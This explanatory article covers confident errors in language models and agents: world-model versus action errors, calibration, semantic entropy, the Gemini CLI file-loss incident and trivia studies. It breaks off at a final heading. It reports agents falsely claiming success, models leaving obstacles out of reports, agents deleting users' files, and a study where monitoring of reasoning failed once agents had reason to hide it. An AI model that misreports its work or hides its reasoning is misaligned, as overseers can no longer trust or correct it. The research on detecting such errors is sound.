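# Detecting confident errors in a language model's internal model of the world

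## Wrong actions, wrong beliefs and misplaced confidence

A large language model is a neural network that learns from vast amounts of text to predict what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. Companies also use the models as agents, which book travel, write and run software, or move files with little supervision. These systems sometimes choose badly despite having a correct picture of their situation, and sometimes choose sensibly based on a false one. The hardest mistakes to catch are confident errors, which are false beliefs that a model holds or states without signs of doubt. Without a hedge in the answer, a reader has less reason to check it, and an agent can take many further steps that depend on the error before anyone looks.

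People often call a fluent falsehood from a language model a "hallucination", but researchers disagree about what the word should cover. Some define it as a fault in the model's internal model of the world, while others treat it mainly as a mismatch between the model's confidence and its accuracy.

### How a language model comes to act

On its own, a language model only turns text into more text. It becomes an agent when a developer wraps it in a program that carries out some of what it writes. Willison (2025) collected 211 definitions of "agent" and settled on "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal." The model receives the task and a record of everything that has happened so far, then writes a command, such as one to open a file or click a button. The program runs the command and adds the result, called the observation, to the text, and the model writes again. Anthropic recommends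 a simple loop like this, alternating between calls to the model and calls to tools, for developers testing their tools.

The agent observes its environment only as text. The model has to fill in whatever an observation leaves out, using its training or earlier parts of the session. "World model" is the usual name for the information a model holds about how its environment works and what state that environment is in. It consists of general beliefs about the world at large, such as a fact, a rule or a street map, and state beliefs about the present situation, such as where the agent is or whether a folder exists.

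This section uses "belief" as a working term and leaves open whether language models truly believe anything. *Are language models rational?* (2024) points out that not every internal representation is a belief, because a belief is supposed to be true and is defective if it is false. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) adds that a representation may not count as a belief if it steers behaviour under one wording of a prompt but not under another. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four criteria for calling a representation belief-like: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use.

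Experimenters often use a less demanding definition of belief. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, use the one from game theory, where a belief is a probability distribution over the things a player cannot see, and note that it need not match the philosophical sense. This definition is enough to ask whether a belief is true and whether the agent acts on it.

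### Three places where a failure can start

Suppose a company tells its agent to pay a printer's invoice for €400 by Friday. The agent might hold a false general belief about the payment system, such as that money leaves as soon as someone enters a payment, when each payment actually waits for a second command to release it. It might hold a false state belief, such as that the account number on file is current, when the printer changed banks last month. Or it might believe all the right things and still type €4,000. Only the mistyped amount is an action error, which is a bad choice made despite correct relevant beliefs.

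The errors also need different fixes. Rereading the printer's latest letter would correct the account number. Rechecking the payment screen might not correct the false rule, because the agent would still take "payment entered" to mean "payment sent". Neither kind of information would help with the mistyped amount.

An observer who sees only the outcome cannot tell these failures apart, and can miss a false belief altogether. Taking just the belief about the account number, there are four combinations:

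| Belief about the account | Outcome | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | The account on file is current. The agent sends €400 and the printer has it by Friday. |
| Right | Wrong | The account is current, but the agent types €4,000. |
| Wrong | Wrong | The printer has changed banks. The agent sends €400 to the old account and the printer goes unpaid. |
| Wrong | Right | The printer has changed banks, but the old bank forwards incoming money for a few months. The €400 arrives on time. |

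When a false belief leads to success, the ledger shows a paid invoice, nobody complains, and the agent's record looks perfect until the forwarding stops. This can easily happen in bounded action loops, which are cycles of acting and observing that end after a few steps and touch only part of the world. When a correct belief is followed by a bad outcome, the outcome points to an action error only if luck played no part. If the bank's network had failed on Friday, for example, the agent would have done nothing wrong.

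Benchmark results include something close to the lucky case, in which a model succeeds despite a wrong belief. In *From Knowing to Acting*, Li, Yue and colleagues (2026) tested how well 18 models judge whether a task needs outside tools. In one setting they asked the model to list the tools it would need, and in another they let it work freely and recorded the tools it used. On tasks that need no tools, such as translation, Qwen3-max passed 95.98% of the time, but its combined score for judging and using tools correctly was 15.52 out of 100. The model had misjudged what the tasks required, and the pass rate did not reflect this because an unnecessary tool call wastes time and money without making the answer wrong.

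Action errors are also well documented, under the name "knowing-doing gap". *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) measured the gap in a repeated choice among options with unknown payoffs, by checking whether the model's written calculation identified the best option and then whether the model chose it. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, found a starker gap in a small maze drawn in text. In three failures they describe, the model correctly answered that a wall blocked one direction and then moved that way. The answer and the move came from separate runs of the model, so the answer is good evidence that the information was available to the model, but weaker evidence that it was active when the model moved.

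Deb and Krishnan (2026), in *STOCKTAKE*, had four recent models manage an importer's stock for 26 simulated weeks. The models could not see the causes of trouble, such as a congested port or a failing supplier, and had to infer them from noisy weekly figures. With each order, the model stated in writing what it thought was happening. All four models named 84–88% of the hidden problems, typically within a week. Yet two of them had higher total costs than a fixed ordering rule that ignores every warning sign. Those two named the problems slightly faster than the two better performers, so judging their understanding of the situation by final cost alone would have been misleading.

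### Confidence and calibration

The agent with the outdated account number might have treated it as settled, or might have flagged it as doubtful and asked. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses "confidence" for an estimate of the probability that one specific answer is correct, and "uncertainty" for how widely belief spreads over all the possible answers.

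There are three common ways to measure a language model's confidence. The first uses the probabilities the model computes for every token (a word or piece of a word) it might write next, and takes the probability it gave to the tokens of its answer. The second is the confidence the model states in writing, such as "I am 90% sure". The third is how often the model's answers agree when an experimenter asks the same question many times, with some randomness in the replies.

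These readings can disagree. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) took fixed answers from five open models on four sets of questions and changed only the text that came before the answer when they measured its token probability. The average score was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. The answers and the models' stated confidence in them stayed the same. An error can therefore look confident on one reading and doubtful on another, so any report of a "confident" error should specify how confidence was measured.

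Asking a model the same question several times sometimes reveals uncertainty that a single answer hides. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong. Each date alone looks like a statement of fact, but the disagreement between them shows that the model was guessing. However, agreement does not prove that an answer is true, as *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) notes, and a model with a stable false belief will give the same wrong answer every time.

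Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy. Suppose a model answers ten questions and is 80% confident in each answer. If eight answers are right, the model is calibrated on those questions, even though two answers are false. Now suppose it is 100% confident in five answers and 60% confident in the other five, and gets four right in each batch. Its average confidence is (5 × 100% + 5 × 60%) / 10 = 80%, which still matches its accuracy because overconfidence in the first batch offsets underconfidence in the second. On average the model is as well calibrated as before, even though one of the answers it was certain of is false.

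A stricter standard would catch this. Kalai and colleagues explain it with a weather forecaster. A minimal standard requires the average forecast chance of rain to match the share of days on which it rains. The stricter one requires a match at every level, so it should rain on about 30% of days with a 30% forecast and on every day with a 100% forecast. The model with five certain answers fails that test. But even the stricter standard permits one false answer in every hundred held at 99%, and the confidence score doesn't distinguish that answer from the others.

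Average accuracy can also hide groups of errors at one level of confidence. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata, 2026) studies a program that estimates how likely a language model's answers are to be correct. The program seemed reliable on computer-security questions where its estimate fell between 70% and 80%, because the average estimate was 76.1% and 74.7% of the answers were correct. But when the model had weighed several plausible answers in its written reasoning before answering, only 50.0% of its answers were correct, compared with 90.6% of the rest. The average estimate was about 76% in both groups.

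### Hallucination as a wrong world model

In *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2026, first released in December 2025), Liu, Gangal and colleagues proposed to define hallucination as inaccurate world modelling that the user can observe in the output. They start from the claim that people who use the word disagree about what counts as true. For example, a model asked where Sherlock Holmes lives might reply that he is fictional and has no address, even if the passage it was given states one. A summarization researcher may call that a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while a researcher on general knowledge may not.

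Their definition requires the evaluator to state the standard in advance. The standard has three parts. A reference world model specifies the possible states of the world, the history of the interaction and the rules. A view function specifies how much of that world the model can see. A conflict policy specifies which source takes precedence when two disagree. Together, these determine whether each claim in the output is labelled true, false or unknown. The output counts as a hallucination if at least one claim is false.

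In the paper's example for agents, a user tells an agent to click the "Submit" button on a payment form that has only "Confirm Payment" and "Cancel" buttons. The agent issues a command to click "Submit" anyway and writes that it is doing so to complete the payment. Both the command and the sentence imply that the button exists, so the agent has hallucinated. If it had read the form correctly but clicked "Cancel", it would have made a planning error, which is a wrong action despite correct beliefs. The paper sets aside incentive errors, in which a model may register its own uncertainty but has learned in training to sound sure anyway.

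The separation is useful, but the formal test does not fully make it. The test covers only the claims in the output, so a birthday that a model makes up on the spot fails in the same way as a false date that the model represents as true. Telling an incentive error from a world-model error requires other evidence. The definition of hallucination is also narrower than "confident error", because it excludes a false belief until the belief shows. The agent that takes an outdated account number to be current has a false belief before it writes or does anything, but it has not yet hallucinated.

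*HalluWorld* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) turned the definition into a benchmark using grid mazes, chess positions and records of command-line work, where software can check every claim against the true state. In the mazes, GPT-5.5 gave false answers to 0.4% of questions about what was directly in view and 25.3% of questions about cause and effect, such as what a given action would lead to. This suggests that strong models have far more trouble predicting what will follow from a situation than reading what is in front of them.

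The rival view, which Kalai and colleagues argue most fully, is that hallucination is mainly a calibration problem. Part of their argument concerns the first stage of training, in which a model learns to imitate text. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear there only once, the resulting model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the data contain no errors. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) had reached the similar result that a well-calibrated predictor of text will produce some falsehoods even under ideal conditions.

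The other part explains why later training does not remove the guesses. Nine of the ten prominent benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues reviewed give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above some threshold t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a mistake. With t at 90%, the penalty is 9 points. An answer given with 80% confidence then has an expected score of 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1, so the model would score higher by abstaining.

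This should work well on the scattered birthdays. It does little about a false belief that the model holds with 99% confidence, because the expected score for answering is 0.99 − 0.01 × 9 = 0.9 and the best policy is still to answer. If the model is calibrated, only about one in a hundred beliefs held at that confidence will be false, but the person relying on the agent still has to find out whether a particular belief is one of them.

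Liu and colleagues answer the calibration view with a second Submit button example, in which the button exists but the agent's internal picture of the page omits it. A well-calibrated agent may notice that it is unsure how to proceed and say so. It then makes no false statement, but it doesn't submit the form either. The example shows that calibration cannot replace an accurate world model, but not that calibration fails to cure hallucination, because an agent that abstains has not hallucinated by Liu and colleagues' own definition. The two views partly address different questions, one about what the model gets wrong and the other about when it should speak. Hu and colleagues, who class hallucination as a form of miscalibration, present their scheme as a way to diagnose failures and do not claim that miscalibration is the only root cause.

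### Ways to find a false belief

Researchers have four main ways to look for confident errors. An external check compares a belief with a source that does not depend on the model, such as a file listing or a reference work. An uncertainty score turns one or more readings of confidence into a number. Semantic entropy, for instance, measures how much a model's repeated answers to one question differ in meaning. With behavioural evidence, an observer infers from the agent's actions what it must have taken to be true. With a probe, researchers look for signs of error in the network's internal activations.

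A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict one property from a model's activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes text. To build one for the invoice agent, a researcher would collect many cases where they already know whether the account on file is current. They would record the activations as the model processes each case, often at the last token before it answers. The probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability that the account is current. Training adjusts the weights until the probabilities fit the known cases, without changing the language model. If the probe then does well on cases it wasn't trained on, the activations contain the information. A truth probe works the same way, but classifies statements by whether the model represents them as true or false.

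Probes sometimes recover more information from a model than questions do. Sobotka and colleagues compared the two methods on five hidden quantities in three games, among them an opponent's card and a secret player's identity. The probes were more accurate on four of the five. To test whether the probes were doing the inference themselves, from raw facts the model had merely copied, the team trained the same simple kind of classifier directly on the facts in the prompt. It came close to the probe on only one quantity, an opponent's habits, which are little more than a count of past moves. On the opponent's type, which takes more inference, its accuracy was near chance.

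Finding information in the activations does not show that the model uses it. Okcu and colleagues edited representations that their probes could read well, but this gave them only limited control over the agent's next move. Probes are also hard to use for finding false beliefs, because researchers usually train them to predict the truth. When such a probe gives a wrong reading on a new case, the model may hold a false belief or the probe may have misread a true one, and researchers cannot tell which from the reading alone.

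## The Gemini CLI file loss: valid commands sent to a folder that did not exist

In July 2025 Google's coding agent, Gemini CLI, lost a user's files while moving them to a new folder. Gemini CLI works in a terminal, the window in which people type commands to a computer. It passes the user's requests to Google's Gemini model and runs the commands the model writes. The commands were ordinary and would have made sense if the new folder had existed, but apparently it did not.

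The user was Anuraag Gupta. Slashdot's *Google Gemini Deletes User's Files* quotes a Mashable report that describes him as a product lead at the cybersecurity firm Cyware who was trying out "vibe coding", or programming by telling a model what you want. Gupta wrote about the loss on his website and reported it to the Gemini CLI project as issue 4586. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1178* dates the loss to 21 July and links to the issue and to Gupta's transcript of the session. His write-up was also discussed at length on Hacker News, a forum for programmers, and a copy of the thread on frontpage includes many quotations from it.

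### From the request to the admission

Gupta was working in a folder he had set aside for experiments with Claude Code, a rival agent from Anthropic. He asked Gemini CLI to rename the folder "AI CLI experiments" and to move the files in it to "anuraag_xyz project". The thread and WinBuzzer's *Google’s Gemini CLI Deletes User Files, Confesses “Catastrophic” Failure* (2025) together give the sequence:

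1. The agent replied, correctly, that it could not rename the folder it was working in. It proposed to create a new folder and move the files there.
2. It ran `mkdir`, the command that creates a folder, for "anuraag_xyz project". The path began with two dots, which stand for the parent folder, so the new folder should have appeared next to the old one. The agent carried on as if it had.
3. It ran `move * "..\anuraag_xyz project"`. The asterisk stands for every file in the current folder.
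4. The asterisk does not cover subfolders, so those stayed behind. The agent then tried to move them separately.
5. Gupta could not find the new folder and asked the agent to undo the move. It tried to retrieve the files from the new folder and failed.
6. The agent wrote "I have failed you completely and catastrophically." It added that `mkdir` had "likely failed silently" and that it had misinterpreted the moves as successful.

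Nobody has established why the folder was missing. One commenter on the thread suspected that its intended location was outside the area where Gemini CLI lets the agent work. The agent gave its own explanation only as "likely", so that is a guess too. The model wrote its admission from the same session text as its earlier messages, so the admission could also be mistaken.

### Where the files went

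According to Gupta, Windows treats a missing destination folder as a new name for the file. It would have renamed each file "anuraag_xyz project" in turn, replacing the previous one, until only the last file survived. WinBuzzer and the AI Incident Database both repeat this explanation. But Gupta warned readers that he knew almost nothing about how these commands work and had written that part with AI help, and the explanation is weak.

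It is right about single files. According to tldr's *move*, a short guide to the command, `move` renames a file when the target is not an existing folder. But it may not be right about commands with an asterisk, like this one. According to the help text in GeeksforGeeks' *move cmd command*, the user can give a new file name only when moving one file. A commenter on frontpage wrote that Windows stops a wildcard move like this one with the message "Cannot move multiple files to a single file", while another wrote that Windows creates the missing folder. Microsoft's page on the command does not cover a missing destination. According to that page, `move` asks before overwriting a file except in a batch script (a saved list of commands), which is how the agent may have run its commands.

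Each explanation predicts something different about the two places where the files could be:

| Explanation | Files in the old folder | Next to the old folder |
|---|---|---|
| Windows gave every file the same name, each replacing the last | None | One file named "anuraag_xyz project" |
| Windows refused to move several files to one name | All of them | Nothing new |
| Windows created the folder during the move | None | A folder holding the files |
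| What Gupta and the agent reported | None | Nothing of that name |

None of the three fits both observations, so it is still unclear what happened to the files. Microsoft's page may not describe the program that ran, because Gupta's transcript comes from PowerShell, a Windows terminal in which `move` is another name for a different command.

Whatever the answer, the agent falsely believed that the folder existed. Gupta looked for it and found nothing.

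### What a reviewer would have seen

Gemini CLI normally shows each proposed command and asks the user to approve or reject it, as Osmani explains in *Gemini CLI Tips and Tricks*. An experienced Windows user reviewing Gupta's session this way would have seen a series of reasonable commands. Creating a folder is harmless, Gupta had asked for the files to be moved into it, and moving the leftover subfolders was a sensible way to finish the job. The `move` command reads the same whether or not the folder exists, so to catch the error, the reviewer would have had to question whether `mkdir` had worked.

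A very cautious reviewer might have asked for a backslash at the end of the destination path, though few people would reject a move command for lacking one. The backslash marks the destination as a folder, which makes the command safe even if the model wrongly believes the folder exists. When a commenter on frontpage tried moving a file to a missing folder with the backslash included, Windows reported that it could not find the path and moved nothing.

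Listing the parent folder after `mkdir` would have exposed the error, because "anuraag_xyz project" would not have been in the list. The agent could then have stopped with every file still in place. WinBuzzer calls this a "read-after-write" check and blames the loss on its absence.

Rereading the session could not have done the same. The agent's record held the `mkdir` command, any output the terminal returned, and the model's later messages, which assumed that the folder existed. If the terminal returned no error, nothing in the record contradicted that assumption. Some tools lose this information before it reaches the model. One commenter had seen coding agents that could not tell whether a terminal command had failed, and others that received only part of a command's output.

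The agent may also have had trouble checking the destination. During the session it repeatedly wrote that it could see only what was inside the project folder, yet it tried to move Gupta's files outside that folder. An agent that can write to a place it cannot read cannot confirm its own work there. A developer can remove the problem by giving the agent the same limits for reading and writing, or by having the program around the model list the folder's contents.

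It matters whether the terminal reported an error, because ignoring a warning is a different fault from never receiving one. In *MIRAGE-Bench*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) call an agent's action hallucinated if it is unfaithful to the task instructions, the session history or what the agent currently observes. Like Liu and colleagues, they do not count bad planning alone as hallucination. By this standard, Gemini's moves were hallucinated if the terminal had returned an error, and probably not if `mkdir` failed without reporting one.

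Zhang and colleagues describe a case that closely resembles Gupta's, except that the warning was plainly visible. An agent has to message several colleagues in a chat program about their invalid passwords. After writing to Mike Chen, it tries to open the conversation with Mark Johnson, but its click command is malformed and the screen stays on Mike. The agent proceeds as if it had switched and sends Mark's password to Mike. The paper lists six kinds of situation that tend to produce hallucinated actions, including this one, in which the environment does not change as expected after an action.

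The researchers freeze a session just before the critical decision and ask a model for the next action. A second language model then judges whether that action fits the frozen record. This makes a rare failure reproducible without a live website or computer, but the judge has only the record to work from. It can catch an agent that overlooks Mike's name on the screen, but if `mkdir` fails and leaves no trace in the record, the judge has no more evidence than the agent.

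### Checking the state instead of the report

An external state check avoids this problem by examining the environment itself. Whoever runs the agent decides before the run what must be true at the end, keeps that condition from the agent, and tests it on the real state once the agent stops. For Gupta's request, a program could save a list of all the files along with a fingerprint of each one's contents, meaning a short code that changes if the contents do. Afterwards it would look for the same names and fingerprints in the new folder. (For a general belief, such as a historical date, the equivalent is to consult a reference work.)

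Fixing the pass condition in advance stops the evaluator from accepting whatever the agent produces. Hiding it from the agent also keeps the agent from tailoring its work to the test instead of doing the task. For example, an agent that knew the test checked only file names could pass by creating empty files.

In 2026 an independent developer used such checks to compare what browser agents reported with what they had done. The agents ran on Mistral Small or gpt-oss-120b, and attempted four small web tasks 20 times each with each model, for 160 runs. The login task succeeded if the page showed a "Logout" link in place of "Login". The developer sorted the runs into three outcomes: the agent did the task, failed and reported the failure, or failed and reported success.

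Each model logged in successfully all 20 times. In the "element count" task, Mistral Small falsely reported success 18 times and gpt-oss-120b 20 times. The figures were 20 and 19 for "dynamic controls", and 12 and 2 for "delete to one", for a total of 91 false reports of success. Another five runs fit none of the three outcomes because Mistral Small reached the step limit before finishing. Of the 155 runs that the agents ended themselves, 64 (41%) succeeded. Since neither model reported failure in any run, someone reading only the final reports could not have identified those 64.

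In 20 runs outside the 160, the developer deliberately broke the login session halfway through, so that the login page came back. Mistral Small reported the problem in 18 of them. Agents seem more likely to report an obvious disruption than a less noticeable failure to complete the task.

These numbers come from one developer, who wrote the test software and checked the results alone. The tasks were few and small, and neither model was among the strongest of 2026, so the 91 false reports do not give a failure rate for agents in general. An external check can also be wrong, even though it is independent of the agent. The developer found five measurement errors. In one, the software gave the agent information about a disturbance that was meant to be unexpected. In another, the analysis script tested for a pattern in a way that could only confirm it.

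### False beliefs and false reports

An agent may falsely report success because it has a false state belief, or because it noticed the problem and left it out of the report. The state check fails in both cases. Better observations can correct a false belief, but they do little for an agent that omits facts it already has. That agent needs different training or instructions on what to report.

The Gemini agent seems to have falsely believed that the new folder existed. When Gupta asked for his files back, the agent tried to retrieve them from that folder, which would have been pointless if it had registered that the folder was missing.

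A run from the same developer's earlier tests is harder to classify. An agent using Llama-3.3-70B logged in, noted that the Logout link indicated a successful login, and then clicked that link. Its belief was right, but the click was an action error because it logged the agent out. The Login link returned, and the agent's final report cited that link as evidence of a successful login. The failed check doesn't show whether the agent misunderstood the new page or repeated its earlier sentence with little regard to what the page showed.

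In November 2026, OpenAI reported omissions in much stronger models too. According to its announcement, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the two new models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks than GPT-6 Astra. But in two tests they more often failed to mention what had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Adding instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions.

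Telling a model to mention obstacles does not tell it which file is missing. If this instruction reduces omissions, the model probably had the information in many of the cases and left it out. However, the instruction might also make the model look for obstacles more carefully while it works, which would correct false beliefs too.

An experiment could distinguish between these explanations by freezing each session after the last action, so that the model could no longer look anything up, and changing only the request for the final report. If the model named the missing file when asked about obstacles but not when asked for an ordinary summary, it had the information and left it out of the summary. If it said in both reports that the file was there, a false belief would be the better explanation. The result would still be imperfect evidence about the original run, because a direct question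 can draw the model's attention to something that had played no part in its original report.

The agent's actions before its report can fill some of that gap. An agent that searches for a file, fails to find it and invents data to replace it has detected the problem. If the model never received the error message and never acted on the problem, there is no reason to think it hid anything.

The model's written reasoning also helps when it mentions the obstacle and the report does not. But it is less reliable when a model has a reason to conceal something. In a separate study of misleading agents, the developer of the browser experiment found that monitoring the agents' reasoning caught every kind of deception tested, but that detection fell to zero once the agents had a reason to hide their reasoning.

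Even clear evidence that a model had the information would not show that it intended to deceive. A model may leave a missing file out of its summary because it has learned to write summaries that emphasize what went well.

### What state checks cost and miss

Someone has to know what to check. It is easy to write down and test the requirement that every file be in the new folder, unchanged. Much of the work people give to agents is more like making code easier to maintain, which is harder to specify and test. Checking every step also takes time, and some results can't be checked. A company can confirm that its agent sent an email, but usually not that the recipient understood it.

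A check also covers only the states it tests. A test of whether Gupta's files had reached the new folder, for example, would not have shown whether the agent had deleted something else while moving them.

A test of the final page can also pass for the wrong reason. In the developer's login tests, the Llama agent failed in 34 of 89 runs, typically by clicking the Logout link, which was the first link on the page. The developer then added three harmless links above it, and the agent passed all 26 runs. The agent still didn't stop when it should have, but the first link was now harmless, so the test found nothing wrong. To find the remaining fault, someone would have to compare the agent's actions, or its stated beliefs at each step, with the state of the page at that moment.

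Some damage is permanent by the time a check finds it. Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux on a handful of cases in which GPT-5.6 deleted users' files by mistake. Most often the user had given Codex full access without a sandbox, a restricted area that limits what an agent can touch. The model tried to change the setting that stores the home folder's location to point to a temporary folder, then deleted the real home folder. If the model believed the change had worked, it had a false state belief much like Gemini's, though Sottiaux's description also fits a simple slip. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev's entire profile directory during routine backup* describes a clearer case, in which the agent mistook a user's home folder for a temporary backup.

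In either case, listing the home folder afterwards would have revealed the damage but not undone it. Before a deletion, the program that runs the model's commands can look up which folder the command would actually remove and refuse unless that folder is on a list of temporary folders. For a move like Gupta's, the program can copy the files, compare the copies with the originals, and delete the originals only if they match.

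## Trivia questions: which confident errors uncertainty scores miss

Listing a folder shows whether it exists, but a general belief, such as which ocean the Java Trench is in, can't be tested as quickly. People often ask a model such questions because they don't know the answer themselves. Uncertainty scores are meant to find errors without looking anything up. They rely on the assumption that when a model hasn't learned an answer, its guesses will vary from one attempt to the next. A program can measure that variation without having the correct answer.

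Trivia questions are convenient for testing uncertainty scores because they come with an answer key, so researchers can count how many wrong answers a score flags. So far, the scores flag many guesses but often miss errors that a model repeats.

### Semantic entropy

The best-known uncertainty score is semantic entropy. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, developed it from a 2023 method by three of the same researchers. It has three steps:

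1. Ask the model the same question several times (ten in their main tests), with enough randomness that the answers can differ.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other in the context of the question, which another language model judges. "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as the same answer to a question about the capital of France.
3. Find the probability p of each group and compute H = −Σ p log p, where the sum runs over all the groups.

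The full method calculates each group's probability from the model's token probabilities. A simpler version uses the share of answers in each group and works about as well.

Suppose someone asks a model what year a small town's bridge opened, and the right answer is 1907. In ten attempts the model answers 1902 four times, 1911 three times, 1898 twice and 1920 once. With natural logarithms, the simpler version gives

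H = −(0.4 log 0.4 + 0.3 log 0.3 + 0.2 log 0.2 + 0.1 log 0.1) ≈ 1.28.

With ten answers, the uncertainty score is highest when no two agree, at log 10 ≈ 2.30. A detector that flags every score above 0.5 would flag this answer.

If the model answers 1902 all ten times, the answers form one group with a probability of 1, so H = −1 × log 1 = 0, the lowest possible score. Ten correct answers of 1907 would also score 0. The formula uses only the probabilities of the groups, so it can't distinguish an error the model always repeats from a correct answer it always gives.

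Farquhar and colleagues tested the score on five sets of questions with six models from 2023. On average, it ranked a randomly chosen right answer as more certain than a randomly chosen wrong one 79% of the time, compared with 69% for a score based on exact wording and 50% for chance. They warned that the method is not suited to consistent errors learned from training data. Such errors still lowered its results in these tests, so the researchers took its success as a sign that many of the models' wrong answers were guesses.

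The score can also mark a correct answer as uncertain. One model, asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, answered "1998" in some attempts and "1 October 1998" in others. Its answer looked uncertain because the grouping step treated these as different meanings.

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) tested newer models on harder questions and found that agreement among repeated answers was a much weaker sign of accuracy. Students on a graduate course asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models each question 50 times. One set of questions was GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science with four options per question. In 77% of the tests on that set, GPT-4.1 chose the same option at least 80% of the time, and that option was wrong in 48% of those cases. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini was less consistent but slightly more accurate overall.

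The 48% figure does not apply to trivia. A model can agree with itself more easily when it chooses from four options than when it writes its own answer, and Ding found that part of the agreement came from the position of the options. But the problem is not confined to one company's models, since a smaller check on three Claude models, including Opus 4.7, also found overconfidence in the strongest one.

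### Rewording the question

Repeating a question word for word tests only whether the answer is stable under that wording. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, also varied the wording. They had two open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, answer TriviaQA and SimpleQA questions from memory.

When a model got the original question wrong, the team looked at its answers under other conditions. They used up to 30 rewordings that added no hints, three instructions to answer briefly, and five settings for the randomness of the replies. The results sort the errors into three groups:

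- A **recoverable error** is one where the model gives the right answer under at least one of these conditions.
- An error is **openly uncertain** if the model never gives the right answer but expresses doubt at least once.
- A **persistent error** is one where the model is wrong under every condition and never expresses doubt.

Kim and colleagues call a recoverable error a "semantic illusion", after a well-known trick question. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, people tend to answer "two", even though they know the ark was Noah's.

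Kim and colleagues call a persistent error a "confabulation", but the semantic entropy paper by Farquhar and colleagues uses the word in nearly the opposite sense, even though Yarin Gal is an author of both papers. Farquhar and colleagues use it for answers that are wrong and arbitrary, so that a different random seed can change them. In their example, a model asked about the target of a cancer drug sometimes names the right variant of a protein and sometimes the wrong one. In the rewording test, this is a recoverable error. Farquhar and colleagues explicitly exclude false answers that a model has learned and always repeats, which Kim and colleagues count as confabulations.

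The two tests also measure different things, so a persistent error can have high semantic entropy and a recoverable one can have none:

| What the model does | Semantic entropy on the original question | Result of the rewording test |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the same wrong answer every time, under every wording | Zero | Persistent |
| Makes up a new wrong answer each time, without expressing doubt | High | Persistent |
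| Always gives the same wrong answer to the original question, but gets a reworded version right | Zero | Recoverable |
| Is sometimes right and sometimes wrong under the same wording | High | Recoverable |

### What happens when a model may say "I don't know"

Kim and colleagues then added a fourth instruction, telling the model to say "I don't know" if it was uncertain, and sorted the errors again. They also ran 14 published methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations, using only the original questions. Seven of the detectors rely on measures of uncertainty. The table shows their average results and the share of errors in each group.

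| | Persistent | Recoverable | Openly uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of errors, without the extra instruction | 36% | 62% | 2% |
| Share of errors, with it | 4% | 64% | 32% |
| Missed by uncertainty-based detectors, without it | 34.2% | 35.6% | 22.9% |
| Missed by uncertainty-based detectors, with it | 50.4% | 35.9% | 30.8% |

Persistent errors fell from 36% of all errors to 4%, and the share of openly uncertain errors rose by nearly as much. Most of the apparently persistent errors therefore came from questions on which the model would express uncertainty if invited to. This fits Kalai and colleagues' argument that models guess because the usual grading never rewards abstaining.

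However, the model did not necessarily stop making those errors. An error counts as openly uncertain if the model says "I don't know" even once, under any condition, even if it still answers the original question wrongly and without a hedge. A user who asks the question in the ordinary way, without asking the model about its doubt, could get the same confident falsehood as before.

The uncertainty-based detectors missed about half of the persistent errors that remained. A likely reason is that the extra instruction removed invented answers, which tend to vary, and left errors that came from stable false beliefs. If so, the detectors missed the errors that semantic entropy, by design, can't detect.

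The 50.4% miss rate is an average over seven very different detectors, with a standard deviation of 33.5 percentage points, so some did far better than others. It also covers only a small group of errors. Miss rates don't count false alarms, so a detector that flagged every answer would have a miss rate of zero.

The detectors gave their highest average scores to openly uncertain answers (0.57, compared with 0.42 for each of the other groups). A detector can therefore do well on a benchmark by flagging questions where the model would have admitted doubt anyway. When the team surveyed 24 first authors of papers on hallucination, 23 said hallucination should be distinguished from uncertainty, but only four said their own work had done so.

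### How recoverable is a recoverable error?

For a typical recoverable error, only 17% of the rewordings led Gemma to the right answer, and 13% led Llama to it. Someone who reworded the question once would probably get another wrong answer, and a vote among the rewordings would usually produce a wrong answer too if the wrong answers agreed. The "recoverable" label means the model can produce the right answer, but it doesn't help a user recognise that answer.

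Some errors may also seem recoverable only because the model guessed luckily. On a question with few plausible answers, such as which ocean contains a trench, a model that guesses enough times will probably be right at least once.

The measured size of the persistent group depends on how many rewordings the researchers try. More rewordings can turn a persistent error into a recoverable one but never the reverse, so the measured share is an upper limit. Kim and colleagues found that about ten rewordings gave fairly stable labels. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) made a similar split between random errors and errors that persist across rewordings, and found that the proportions on some sets of questions depended heavily on the model. The 36% and 4% figures come from two small models and a filtered set of questions, so the figures for leading models could be quite different.

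The distinction still helps in choosing a remedy, because methods based on uncertainty corrected about 30% of recoverable errors but only 2–4% of persistent ones.

### Certain errors on questions the model can answer

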